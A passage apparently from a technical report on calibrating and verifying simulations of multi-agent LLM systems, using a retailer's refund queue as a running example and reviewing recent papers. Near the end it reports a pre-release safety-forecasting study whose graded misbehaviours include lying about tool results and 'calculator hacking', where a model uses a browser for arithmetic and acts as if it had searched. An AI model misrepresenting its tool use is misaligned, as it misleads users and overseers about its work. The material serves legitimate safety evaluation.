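$$\hat\mu(\theta)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,K(\theta_i,\theta),$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the settings already simulated, $K$ measures how near each of them is to the new one, and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from the outputs of those runs. The emulator also gives an uncertainty, which is usually smaller near past runs.

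The modeller then calculates how implausible each setting is:

$$I(\theta)=\frac{|y-\hat\mu(\theta)|}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{em}}^2(\theta)+\sigma_{\text{model}}^2+\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}}.$$

Here $y$ is the recorded value, and the three terms under the root allow for errors in the emulator, in the simulator itself and in the records. Modellers usually discard settings that score above 3, because at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. Suppose the three standard deviations in the refund example are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1 minutes, which combine to 0.27. A speed of 15 decisions an hour gives a prediction of 4 minutes against the recorded 5, so it scores 3.7 and is discarded. A speed of 14 gives 4.29 minutes and scores 2.7, so it is kept for the next round. Fresh runs in that round make the emulator more accurate over the smaller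 region that is left.

In *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Covasim, a COVID-19 model with 225,000 agents representing the 2.25 million residents of the Seattle area. They divided the range of each of its four unknown parameters, such as the transmission rate, into 40 values, giving 2.56 million combinations. Simulating them all would have taken nearly two and a half years, but the emulator evaluated them in minutes. After four rounds of history matching, 0.82% of the combinations remained. They then ran approximate Bayesian computation on the emulator to obtain the posterior. The whole process took 5,300 runs of the simulator, whereas an earlier search had used more than 100,000.

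O'Gara and colleagues set the terms for errors in the simulator and in the records to zero, which raises the scores and rules out some settings that a more cautious allowance would have kept. This would be risky for the refund simulation, where copies push arrivals to 288 an hour during the surge. A simulator without the resubmission rule could reach that number only with an escalation rate of 24%, twice the real one. Allowing for errors in the simulator would at least keep the modeller from becoming confident in such a value.

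An emulator can be limited to the time period it was built for. Robertson, Safta and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Calibration for Stochastic Agent-Based Models in Epidemiology with Stein Variational Inference*, built an emulator of CityCOVID, which simulates about 2.6 million people in Chicago moving between 1.3 million places. Earlier work had cut CityCOVID's nine key parameters to the four that mattered most. The emulator predicts hospital admissions and deaths for each of 95 days, and the researchers checked it against outputs of the full model. It treats the days as a fixed list, so it cannot predict beyond day 95.

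Robertson and colleagues also averaged 50 random runs at each setting and emulated only the average. That may be enough for an epidemic curve, but R3 concerns the worst 1% of shifts, and the retailer can learn very little about those from the average queue. O'Gara and colleagues used an emulator better suited to such questions, because it estimates how much runs vary at each setting from 20 or more repeats. But a Gaussian process tends to smooth over sudden jumps, and the refund queue jumps at its tipping point, so the retailer would need extra runs there.

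### Training a network to do the fitting

Neural posterior estimation trains a neural network to go straight from a log to the plausible parameter values. The retailer would draw perhaps 10,000 settings from the prior and simulate a shift with each. The network receives a simulated log $x^{(r)}$ and learns to assign a high probability to the setting $\theta^{(r)}$ that produced it. Training adjusts the network's weights $\phi$ to maximise

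$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log q_\phi\bigl(\theta^{(r)}\mid x^{(r)}\bigr),$$

where $q_\phi$ is the distribution the network puts out. That distribution usually comes from a normalising flow, which bends a simple bell curve into a more complicated shape. Once training is over, the retailer feeds in a real log and gets a posterior without running the simulator again, and it can do the same with tomorrow's log.

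A sequential version draws new settings after each round from the current posterior for the real log, and corrects for this uneven sampling during training. This takes fewer simulation runs, but it specialises the network to that one log.

Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, reduced the number of simulator runs from 10,000 to 1,000. A second network learned from these runs and generated 9,000 artificial examples to train on. They tested the method on two versions of an asset market model with four unknown parameters, for which a slower method can calculate a reference posterior. In both versions, the average error over ten fits was lower than with the standard method. The average time fell from 65 minutes to 10 in one version and from 68 to 16 in the other.

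The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the gain in speed. The median error did not improve in the second version, and each version had only one simulated record to fit. It is also unclear whether the artificial examples caused the gain. When Zhang and colleagues held the rest of the method fixed, adding the examples improved nine of ten fits in the first version and worsened eight of ten in the second, by one measure of error.

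A trained network also depends on the configuration of the simulator that produced its examples. If the retailer hires two more reviewers, waits get shorter, and a network trained on shifts with ten may overestimate how fast each reviewer works. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, tested this kind of change on another market model. They trained a network with 10,000 runs and then increased how strongly the simulated traders favour the more attractive strategy. After the change, the original network's 90% intervals should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but they did so 83.1%, 87.0% and 92.2% of the time for the three parameters.

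That result comes from 77 test records, so a shortfall of three or four points could be chance. In a separate check on 100 records, the network also tended to overestimate the same parameter, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The cause is harder to identify because the researchers had used the sequential version and trained the network around a single record, so it might have done badly on other records even without the change.

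Updating the old network took 2,500 runs and brought the figure for the weak parameter to between 88.8% and 92.9%, depending on the method. The benefit of keeping an old network seems to vary between models. In the asset-market model from their other paper, an updated network had a median error of 0.14, compared with 0.71 for a single new network trained on the same number of runs. In a third model, the two performed about equally well.

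The check on 100 records, called simulation-based calibration, works for any method that produces a posterior. The tester draws a setting from the prior, simulates a log with it, runs the method on the log, and notes where the true setting ranks among, say, 999 samples from the resulting posterior. Over many repeats, every rank should be equally common. Too many low ranks mean the method overestimates, and too many at both ends mean its intervals are too narrow. Since the simulator supplies both the logs and the true settings, the test cannot show whether the simulator resembles the real system.

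### When different values fit equally well

Sometimes the records cannot settle the question, however good the method is. Take the standard queueing model, in which cases arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$ and each of 10 reviewers decides them at a rate $\mu$, with exponentially distributed decision times. In the long run, the probability that $n$ cases are waiting or under review is

$$P(n)=P(0)\,\frac{a^n}{n!}\quad(n\le 10),\qquad P(n)=P(10)\left(\frac{a}{10}\right)^{n-10}\quad(n>10),$$

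with $a=\lambda/\mu$. The two rates appear only as a ratio. With 48 cases an hour and 12 decisions per reviewer the ratio is 4, and with 60 cases and 15 decisions it is also 4. If all the retailer has is occasional readings of the queue, it can collect them for years and never find out which pair is right. Statisticians say that the parameters are not identifiable from such data.

| | 48 cases an hour, 12 decisions per reviewer | 60 cases an hour, 15 decisions per reviewer |
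|---|---|---|
| Distribution of queue lengths | same | same |
| Share of cases that have to queue | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Average wait of those that queue | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Average time from escalation to decision | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Queue growth if 96 more cases an hour arrive | 24 an hour | 6 an hour |
| Time for that queue to reach 40 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The last two rows show why the difference matters. Both pairs describe an ordinary day equally well, but if faulty goods add 96 cases an hour, the wrong pair overstates the retailer's available time by five hours. Waiting times show which pair is right, and a count of arrivals would too.

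O'Gara and colleagues found a similar problem with the Covasim parameters. A higher transmission rate fitted the data about as well as a lower one if contacts at work and in the community were less infectious. This trade-off appeared as a long, narrow band in the set of surviving combinations, but a single best-fitting pair would have hidden it.

Some parameters have no effect on ordinary records. One is the share of resubmitted copies that reviewers recognise, because on most days nobody resubmits anything. The posterior for that share will look just like the prior, so the retailer shouldn't treat it as a finding.

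It could learn the share from a small drill that leaves only three of the ten reviewers on duty. They decide 36 of the 48 cases that arrive each hour, so after an hour 12 cases are waiting and a new one faces a 20-minute wait. The first copies arrive 20 minutes later. The other seven reviewers then return, and all ten can decide 120 cases an hour, more than the 96 that would arrive even if every case came in twice. Some customers would get a late answer, but the drill is easy to stop. This fits Reid and colleagues' advice to combine simulation with observed data and to increase exposure to possible harm in stages.

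### Checks on held-out records

The retailer should keep some records out of the fitting and test whether the simulation predicts them. For example, it could fit the simulation to records from January through March and test it on April. It should hold out whole shifts because cases from the same shift share a queue, and a random split would put cases closely related to the test cases into the fitting data. If the simulation's 90% ranges are right and the shifts are roughly independent, a shift's average decision time should fall inside its range in about 81 of April's 90 shifts, and a count from 75 to 87 would be within normal variation.

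The test should include quantities not used in the fitting, such as the longest queue of each shift. Which fit looks best can depend on the test. In the first version of their asset market, Zhang and colleagues found that the standard method reproduced the recorded price path most closely, although its posterior was further from the reference than the new method's.

Rerunning a fitted simulation with new random seeds does not test it against new data. O'Gara and colleagues ran 50 settings from their posterior with new seeds, and the results still matched the diagnoses and deaths of spring 2020. This showed that the match did not depend on particular seeds, but they had fitted the model to the same data. When they extended the runs into the summer, simulated infections spiked after the stay-at-home order ended, and simulations from an earlier fit, which had taken more computation, appeared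 to follow the data more closely.

Unusual records are the most useful ones to hold out. Suppose the retailer's logs include a three-hour surge with an escalation rate of 12%. A simulator without the resubmission rule would predict a queue of about 72 cases by the end, while the real queue would have passed 200. Given such a gap, the retailer should search the trace for a missing rule before adjusting any parameters.

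## Estimating failure rates and choosing settings in simulation

With a fitted simulation, the retailer can run thousands of shifts and count how many have a queue of more than 40 cases, which R3 allows in at most 1% of shifts. Statistical model checking is this kind of counting with a stated margin of error. The retailer simulates a shift with a new random seed, checks the property on the trace and records a pass or a failure. After many repeats, it calculates a range for the probability of failure. The method needs only a simulator that runs, so it works even when nobody can derive the system's behaviour from the rules of its parts. Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* for robot swarms, which have this difficulty.

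### How many runs are enough

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure would be $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=299$. So 299 independent runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the failure rate. This test of R3 needs the fewest runs, but good systems often fail it. A system that exceeds the limit in 0.5% of shifts, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time.

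A plan of 473 runs that allows one failure gives the same bound, and a reliable system is more likely to pass it. But the retailer has to choose its plan before it starts. If it runs 299 shifts and extends the test to 473 whenever it sees exactly one failure, a system with a 1% failure rate will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Estimating the rate takes more runs than bounding it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed rate lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

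$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of half a percentage point and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's formula requires 73,778 runs. The formula is simple and gives the number of runs in advance, whatever the true failure rate. But it is wasteful, because it has to allow for a rate near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against it for this reason and recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. For a margin of one percentage point, Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with Hoeffding's 18,445, and the difference is larger for rates near zero. For example, five failures in 1,000 runs give a range of 0.16% to 1.16%, which is already a margin of about half a point, though it doesn't settle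 whether the system meets R3.

If the retailer only wants a verdict, the sequential probability ratio test usually gets there sooner, because it weighs the evidence after every run and stops when that evidence is strong enough. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe how the tester first picks two rates with a gap between them, here an acceptable $p_0$ of 0.5% and an unacceptable $p_1$ of 1%. After $m$ runs with $d$ failures, the ratio

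$$\Lambda=\frac{p_1^{\,d}(1-p_1)^{m-d}}{p_0^{\,d}(1-p_0)^{m-d}}$$

measures how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good one. For an error chance of about 5% each way, the retailer rejects the settings once the ratio reaches 19 and accepts them once it falls to 1/19. Each failure doubles the ratio, and each clean run lowers it by half a percent. The test therefore accepts after 585 clean runs, and every failure adds about 138 to that number. If the true rate is 0.5%, it takes roughly 1,700 runs on average, whereas a test of fixed size needs about 3,100 for the same error chances. In return, the retailer gets no estimate of the rate, and if the true rate is 0.7%, either verdict may come out.

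Running this many simulations is quick with stand-ins that need little computation, but slow with language models. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) puts one language-model agent into a simulated town of about 320 agents, who move house when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. At that speed, 299 runs would take a day and a half, and 73,778 would take just over a year. Twenty runs were enough to estimate the average share of contented agents, which was the paper's question, but its tool decides when to stop by checking after each run whether the confidence interval is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues class that rule as unsound because it produces wrong intervals more often than the stated confidence allows. Of the ten tools they surveyed for this kind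 of stopping, only two used a sound method by default.

### Why the bounds concern only the simulator

The 299 shifts come from the simulator, so the bound applies only to the simulator's failure rate. Suppose the queue passes 40 in every shift with a faulty batch and almost never otherwise. If the builder has assumed one faulty batch in 500 shifts, the simulated failure rate is 0.2%, and more runs will only estimate that rate more precisely. If faulty batches actually come once in 50 shifts, the true rate is 2%, twice what R3 allows. Correcting this error requires evidence from the deployed system.

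Legay and Delahaye also require every undecided choice in the model to have a probability. For example, when two refund agents check a customer's running total at almost the same moment, the model needs a probability for which goes first. If the builders make either order equally likely, they are assuming the same of the real servers, and the estimated rate of R2 violations depends on that assumption.

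### Failures too rare to wait for

Suppose one claim in a million ends in an unapproved payment above \$500. The agents handle 28,800 claims a day, so this would happen about once every five weeks. To show by plain simulation that the rate is no higher than that, the retailer would need to simulate three million claims without a violation, which takes 30 million model calls at ten calls a claim.

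Importance splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) describes it as dividing a rare property into a sequence of less rare levels and estimating the chance of getting from each level to the next. To estimate how often the queue reaches 80 cases, the retailer could use levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80. It starts 1,000 runs, saves the state of each one that reaches 20, restarts 1,000 runs from those saved states, and repeats this for each later level. If a tenth of the runs reach the next level each time, the estimated probability is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000, after 4,000 partial runs. With 4,000 ordinary runs, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

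*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out that the choice of levels strongly affects efficiency, and queue length may be a poor choice here. A faulty batch triples the escalations in one jump, before the queue has grown, so there is no gradual build-up to split into levels. The retailer would do better to simulate shifts with a faulty batch separately. If 60% of those shifts go over the limit, and its records show a faulty batch in one shift out of 200, the failure rate from this cause is 0.3%.

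Levels are harder to define for text, because a partial answer has no simple measure like queue length. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, group partial answers by the model's internal activity, which gives early hints of where an answer is heading. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with weight 0.01, and four look dangerous. The method replaces those four with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.04, so each copy weighs 0.0008, and thins the other 96 to 50. If ten of the dangerous copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.008. The researchers prove that the estimate is right on average however the partial answers are grouped, although a bad grouping wastes computing time.

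Importance sampling instead changes the model so that it fails more often, then weights each output by its original probability divided by its new one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a copy of the model to produce the failure more often. For one family of events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates are still rough. In tests on GPT-2, a very small model, they were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeats, on average across events rarer than $10^{-7}$.

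Both methods apply to one model answering one fixed prompt. As published, they also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. Splitting should also work for a team of agents if the operator can save and copy the entire simulation, including every agent's memory and every message in transit.

Fault injection measures what happens once something has gone wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between language-model agents. Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. To get the failure rate from this cause, an operator has to multiply that percentage by the frequency of faults. If one task in 10,000 suffers such a fault, the rate is about 0.008%. Iannillo, Owotogbe and Natella (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*,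 used a more realistic mix of faults, drawn from 57,240 public discussion threads about tool software. Under those faults, the agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But bug reports don't record the calls that worked, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often faults occur.

A tester can also make a whole agent faulty. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that hierarchical teams lost the least performance, 12.1% and 9.2% under its two ways of introducing errors. In the message experiments by Zhou and colleagues, however, hierarchical teams succeeded in 3.2% of faulted runs, compared with 53.0% for flat teams, mostly because the missing evidence could reach the agent meant to read it by another route. A team's resilience to one kind of fault is evidently a poor predictor of its resilience to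 another.

In the refund example, an agent that escalates everything sends the reviewers 6 cases an hour instead of 0.24. Thirteen such agents out of 200 are enough to exceed the reviewers' capacity on an ordinary day. This calculation proves that the failure is possible and shows how it would happen, but it doesn't show how likely the failure is, because nobody knows how often 13 agents that share a model go wrong at the same time. Searching for an input that triggers a failure doesn't give a probability either, as Yang and colleagues note about attempts to provoke models into misbehaving.

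### Choosing the settings

The simplest way to choose settings is a sweep, where the retailer simulates every combination on a grid and compares the results. A longer resubmission timer delays the runaway, but only more reviewers can keep a 12% surge from pushing the queue past 40. The table shows the average hourly change in the queue during such a surge, before any resubmissions, for three speeds that were still plausible after the fitting in the previous section.

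| Reviewers | At 13 decisions an hour each | At 12 | At 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +14 | +24 | +34 |
| 11 | +1 | +12 | +23 |
| 12 | stays short | 0 | +12 |
| 13 | stays short | stays short | +1 |
| 14 | stays short | stays short | stays short |

At the best-fitting speed of 12, a retailer that wants to save on wages might stop at 12 reviewers, who can decide exactly as many cases as arrive. Any bad luck then lengthens the queue, and nothing shortens it again until the surge ends. At the slowest plausible speed, only 14 reviewers keep up. Choosing for the worst plausible case means picking the settings

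$$s^*=\arg\min_s\,\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\,P_{\text{fail}}(s,\theta),$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of parameter values that survived the fitting. If several settings keep the worst case within R3, the retailer can take the cheapest of them. The result depends heavily on how far $\Theta$ extends, since one far-fetched value can force the retailer to pay for reviewers it will never need. Averaging over the posterior is cheaper and makes sense if the retailer can put up with a bad outcome now and then.

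The number of simulations in a sweep grows quickly with the number of settings. Four settings with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, and running each combination 299 times takes about three million simulated shifts. Surrogate-based optimisation instead simulates a few dozen combinations and uses the results to train an emulator that predicts an outcome such as the margin below the queue limit. It then simulates the combination with the highest value of $\hat\mu(s)+2\hat\sigma(s)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the predicted margin and $\hat\sigma$ its uncertainty, so that it tries both promising and unexplored settings. After each result it updates the emulator and repeats. *Development of Self-organising Emergent Applications with Simulation-Based Numerical Analysis* (De Wolf, Holvoet and Samaey, 2006) describes a related approach for systems such as fleets of automated transport vehicles,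 in which a numerical algorithm steers the simulations while it analyses them.

When the retailer tests many combinations, some will also pass by luck. If it tests 100 combinations that each fail in just over 1% of shifts, about five will complete 299 runs without a failure by chance. It should therefore retest the combination it chooses with new random seeds.

New seeds don't help against errors in the simulator, and an optimiser tends to find these too. For example, ordinary records don't show how many resubmitted copies the reviewers recognise. If the builder assumes that they recognise all of them, resubmission adds no work in the simulation, and a shorter timer only means that lost messages turn up sooner. The optimiser will then choose the shortest timer available, such as five minutes. If the reviewers in fact recognise no copies, that timer lowers the real tipping point from 80 cases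 to 20. Including that possibility in $\Theta$ would have prevented the mistake, but somebody has to think of it first. To guard against errors that nobody has thought of, the retailer can stay close to settings it has already used and rerun the winning settings with the deployed agents in place of the stand-ins.

### Language-model drivers on a ring road

Settings near a threshold are risky even when the simulator is correct, and an experiment with simulated traffic gives some numbers. In 2008, Japanese researchers asked 22 people to drive steadily around a 230-metre circle, and stop-and-go waves formed without any obstacle. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) repeated the experiment in simulation with language models as the drivers.

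Each of the 22 cars had its own instance of GLM-4-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Twice a second, the model received the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed and the last five seconds of these readings. It output its reasoning and a change in speed of up to 2 metres per second. Ordinary code converted this change into acceleration and overrode the model's choice when needed to prevent collisions. A run covered 300 simulated seconds and took 13,200 model calls and an estimated 10 to 15 hours of real time. The researchers ran the main conditions with three random seeds.

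The cars averaged 5.44 metres per second, and their speeds varied with a standard deviation of 2.12. Cars driven by a standard car-following formula averaged 7.81 with almost no variation. Six controls tested other explanations for the waves:

| What drove the cars | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 2.12 |
| Formula alone | under 0.001 |
| 1. Formula with random jolts | 0.157 |
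| 2. Formula with jolts that last about half a second | 0.366 |
| 3. Formula with different parameters in each car | under 0.001 |
| 4. Formula with a half-second delay | under 0.001 |
| 5. A different formula, worst run | 0.035 |
| 6. Language model, randomness setting from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.97 to 2.18 |

Qi and Guan attribute the waves to drivers who reach different decisions in nearly the same situation. Ten seconds into one run, three cars had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two slowed down slightly, and the one with the smallest gap sped up. Such differences gradually shrink the gaps until a car has to brake hard, and the braking passes backwards from car to car. The drivers considered safety throughout in their written reasoning.

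They then mixed the two kinds of driver. With 22 cars on the ring (95.7 per kilometre), none of 3 runs jammed when two of the cars were model-driven. Jams formed in 3 of 10 runs with four model-driven cars, 6 of 11 with five, and all 10 with six. The researchers put the threshold at five cars, a share of about 0.23. The threshold share was higher with fewer cars on the ring, at about 0.50 for 78.3 cars per kilometre and 0.79 for 60.9. At 43.5 cars per kilometre, no share produced a jam.

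With four model-driven cars, traffic jams in 30% of runs, so an operator who ran three tests would have a one-in-three chance of seeing no jam and approving the setting. The three runs with two model-driven cars produced no jams, but they only put the 95% upper bound on the jam rate at 63%. The threshold also depends on traffic density, which the operator doesn't control. With the model in a third of the cars, traffic flows freely when there are 18 cars on the ring and jams when there are 22. A safe share therefore has to allow for the densest traffic the operator expects and for error in the estimated threshold.

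This shows that careful language-model agents can be unstable as a group, but only in one simulated system. The figure of 0.23 doesn't carry over to a longer road. When the researchers doubled both the ring's length and the number of cars, none of three runs jammed at a share of 0.27, although all ten runs on the short ring had jammed at that share. The study also used a single model and a single Chinese prompt, which told the drivers that precise speed didn't matter. These drivers were designed partly to reproduce the human waves, so the resemblance is not independent evidence.

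The noise controls are also weaker than they look, because they add jolts to cars that the formula constantly steers back towards a steady gap. The study describes safety code that applies the formula's correction to a model-driven car only when the gap is below 2.5 metres and still closing. No control sent random speed changes through that code, so any erratic driver without constant correction might produce the waves. Qi and Guan name another missing test, in which all the model-driven cars share one target speed. But the safety code is probably not the sole cause, because in a single run with most of it removed, speeds varied even more and the simulation recorded 7,848 collisions.

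### Phase transitions and chaos

Physicists call a sharp change in collective behaviour at a critical value a phase transition, as when water freezes. Strictly, the term applies to systems so large that the change is perfectly sharp. With 22 cars, the change is more gradual, and for a few settings around the threshold the outcome depends on chance. Repeated simulations can show that about half of the runs with five model-driven cars jam and that nearly all runs with six do, but they cannot predict whether the next run with five will jam.

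Agents that learn from each other's effects can cross a threshold of their own. Suppose the retailer splits its reviewers into a desk of three and a desk of seven, and the agents learn which one is less busy. The load per reviewer is equal when the small desk gets 30% of the cases. Let $x_t$ be its share on day $t$, and suppose that each day the agents adjust the odds of choosing it according to the imbalance:

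$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}-a\,(x_t-0.3).$$

The number $a$ measures how strongly they react. Near the balance point, each daily update multiplies any deviation by $1-0.21a$. With $a=4$, only 16% of the deviation is left the next day. With $a=9$, the deviation changes sign each day and keeps 89% of its size, so it takes about 20 days to shrink to a tenth. Above $a=9.5$, deviations grow. Slow recovery from small disturbances is a warning that a threshold may be near, and an operator can look for it in simulation without crossing the threshold.

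At $a=12$, the small desk's share alternates between about 54% and 6%. As $a$ rises further, the cycle gets longer, and eventually the share can become chaotic. The share still follows the equation with no randomness, but a tiny difference in its starting value eventually leads to a very different sequence. If errors double every day, an error of 0.1 percentage points grows to 10 points within a week, and measuring the starting share ten times as precisely extends the useful forecast by only three or four days.

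The long-run average stays predictable. Adding up the equation over many days gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t=0.3-\frac{1}{aT}\left(\ln\frac{x_{T+1}}{1-x_{T+1}}-\ln\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}\right),$$

and because the log-odds stay within fixed limits, the last term vanishes as $T$ grows. So the small desk gets 30% of the cases on average, whether the share is steady, cyclic or chaotic. This particular guarantee depends on the learning rule, and it would be little comfort to the retailer anyway. At 80 cases an hour, well within the capacity of ten reviewers, the 54% days send 43 cases an hour to a desk that can decide 36. The retailer can still estimate how often the queue gets too long by simulating many shifts from varied starting points and counting the failures, even if nobody can forecast which day will be the next bad one.

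## How far simulated results hold in deployment

Suppose the retailer has simulated thousands of shifts and found that the queue exceeds 40 cases in 0.2% of them, well within R3. R3 applies to real shifts, though, and the real system may still fail it. The simulated pass would then be a false clearance. Several studies from 2026 measured how far simulated results differ from real ones, and some traced the causes.

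### Sources of mismatch

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between simulation and deployment into observations, actions, dynamics and rewards, a scheme roboticists already use.

Simulated observations tend to be cleaner than real ones. Liu and colleagues cite tests of agents calling software tools, in which switching the instructions from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied Chinese words into fields where the software expected English. The retailer would miss this fault if all its simulated customers wrote in English.

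The available actions can differ too. A simulation might offer one refund tool, while the real system also has a store-credit tool and an old refund function with almost the same name. The dynamics, or what happens after an action, may not match either. Real services time out or return incomplete answers, and an agent whose payment call times out after the money has left may pay again. Rewards differ when the simulation doesn't score what the operator wants, for example by scoring correct decisions but ignoring cost and delay.

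The other participants in a multi-agent system should have their own entry, because records from before the release can't show how people will respond to the new agents. Customers who discover which wording gets a claim approved may start using it, and reviewers who face a long queue may read each case less carefully.

The combined effect can be severe. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested a simulation-trained agent on two systems, one with real-world inputs and one that was fully real. On a scale normalised to human performance, the agent scored below 0.03 on both. The refund agents are only tested in simulation, which is less risky than being trained there.

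### Paired trials in a smart home

To measure false clearance directly, a tester can run the same scenario in simulation and in reality and compare the verdicts on the same property. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did this with smart-home devices. For a property $\phi$, they define the false clearance risk as

$$\mathrm{FCR}_\phi=\Pr\bigl[V_T^\phi(x)=\text{fail}\;\big|\;V_Q^\phi(x)=\text{pass}\bigr],$$

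where $x$ is a scenario, $V_Q$ is the simulator's verdict and $V_T$ is the verdict in deployment. A simulator that hardly ever passes anything could score well on this measure, so they also report how many passes it gave and how many trials lacked usable evidence.

The simulator passed all 240 trials in which a program switched a light on or off, but 42 of them failed in the real home, a false clearance risk of 17.5%. The failures were detected by a camera, which was tested in each session to confirm that it could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one. In each failure, the light had not yet changed when it was checked, a fraction of a second after the command. The lights eventually settled into the right state in all 240 trials. The home's own software reported the wrong state at the moment of the check in 20 trials, so an operator who relied on its log would have missed many of the failures.

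A quarter-second delay does no harm when a lamp is switching off, but the same delay in updating a customer's running total at a payment service could let two refund agents together break R2. A simulation in which the service updates instantly would never show this failure.

Zhan and colleagues also ran 160 of the trials on a second simulator, which agreed with the first whenever both produced a verdict. Its false clearance risk was slightly lower, at 21 of 120 compared with 30 of 160, but only because its clock moved in steps of a tenth of a second, so it had to skip the 40 fastest checks. Requiring a pass from both simulators would have caught no additional false clearances, because both leave out the same delay.

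Past physical trials were a better guide. The researchers estimated failure rates from one set of trials, then used them unchanged to predict failures when a door sensor triggered a lamp, a combination they had not yet measured physically. Here the original pass came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from the simulator. In all 11 sessions, the predictions beat a baseline that ignored which property was being checked. But in seven of the last eight sessions, a simple table of each device's usual delays did even better. Curtains kept the lighting controlled in those sessions, and the researchers suspect that such a table works best when conditions don't change.

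In each audit, the operator can clear the simulated pass if qualified evidence from the deployment supports it, must escalate if simulated passes turned into real failures, and should abstain if the evidence isn't good enough to tell. Abstaining prevents a missing measurement from counting as a success.

The 17.5% figure doesn't apply to other homes, let alone to refund agents. The physical tests covered lights and sensors, not groups of interacting agents, and all the prediction results come from one home. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false clearances about the reported or final state, because the software there waited for the device to confirm a change before recording it. The cameras at those sites were too slow to check the first fraction of a second.

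The method itself would transfer. The retailer can feed the recorded claims from each real shift into its simulator and compare the simulated queue with the real one. With three shifts a day, it can make about 90 comparisons a month and count how often the real queue reached 40 when the simulated one stayed below it.

### Forecasting a new model's failures

A comparison like that needs a system that is already running. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a model's behaviour before release. OpenAI takes real conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the result of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast.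 After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

The forecasts usually predicted the direction of larger changes correctly. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the standard tests in 7 (54%). In three of the six cases that the standard tests missed, neither model had failed on the test prompts, so the tests predicted no change. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16.

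But the simulation showed no overall gain over assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better ($p=0.66$). Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes that assumption hard to beat. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in eight. It is therefore most useful to an operator when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, although the operator can't know in advance whether it will.

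The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a prediction of no change would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of such errors, the inputs and the simulated environment. They reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, where the inputs were right, so any remaining error had to come from the environment. They then compared those results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations to isolate the effect of the inputs. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor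 of about 2.5. The researchers suspect their software for producing replies differed from the production software, and they have since fixed this.

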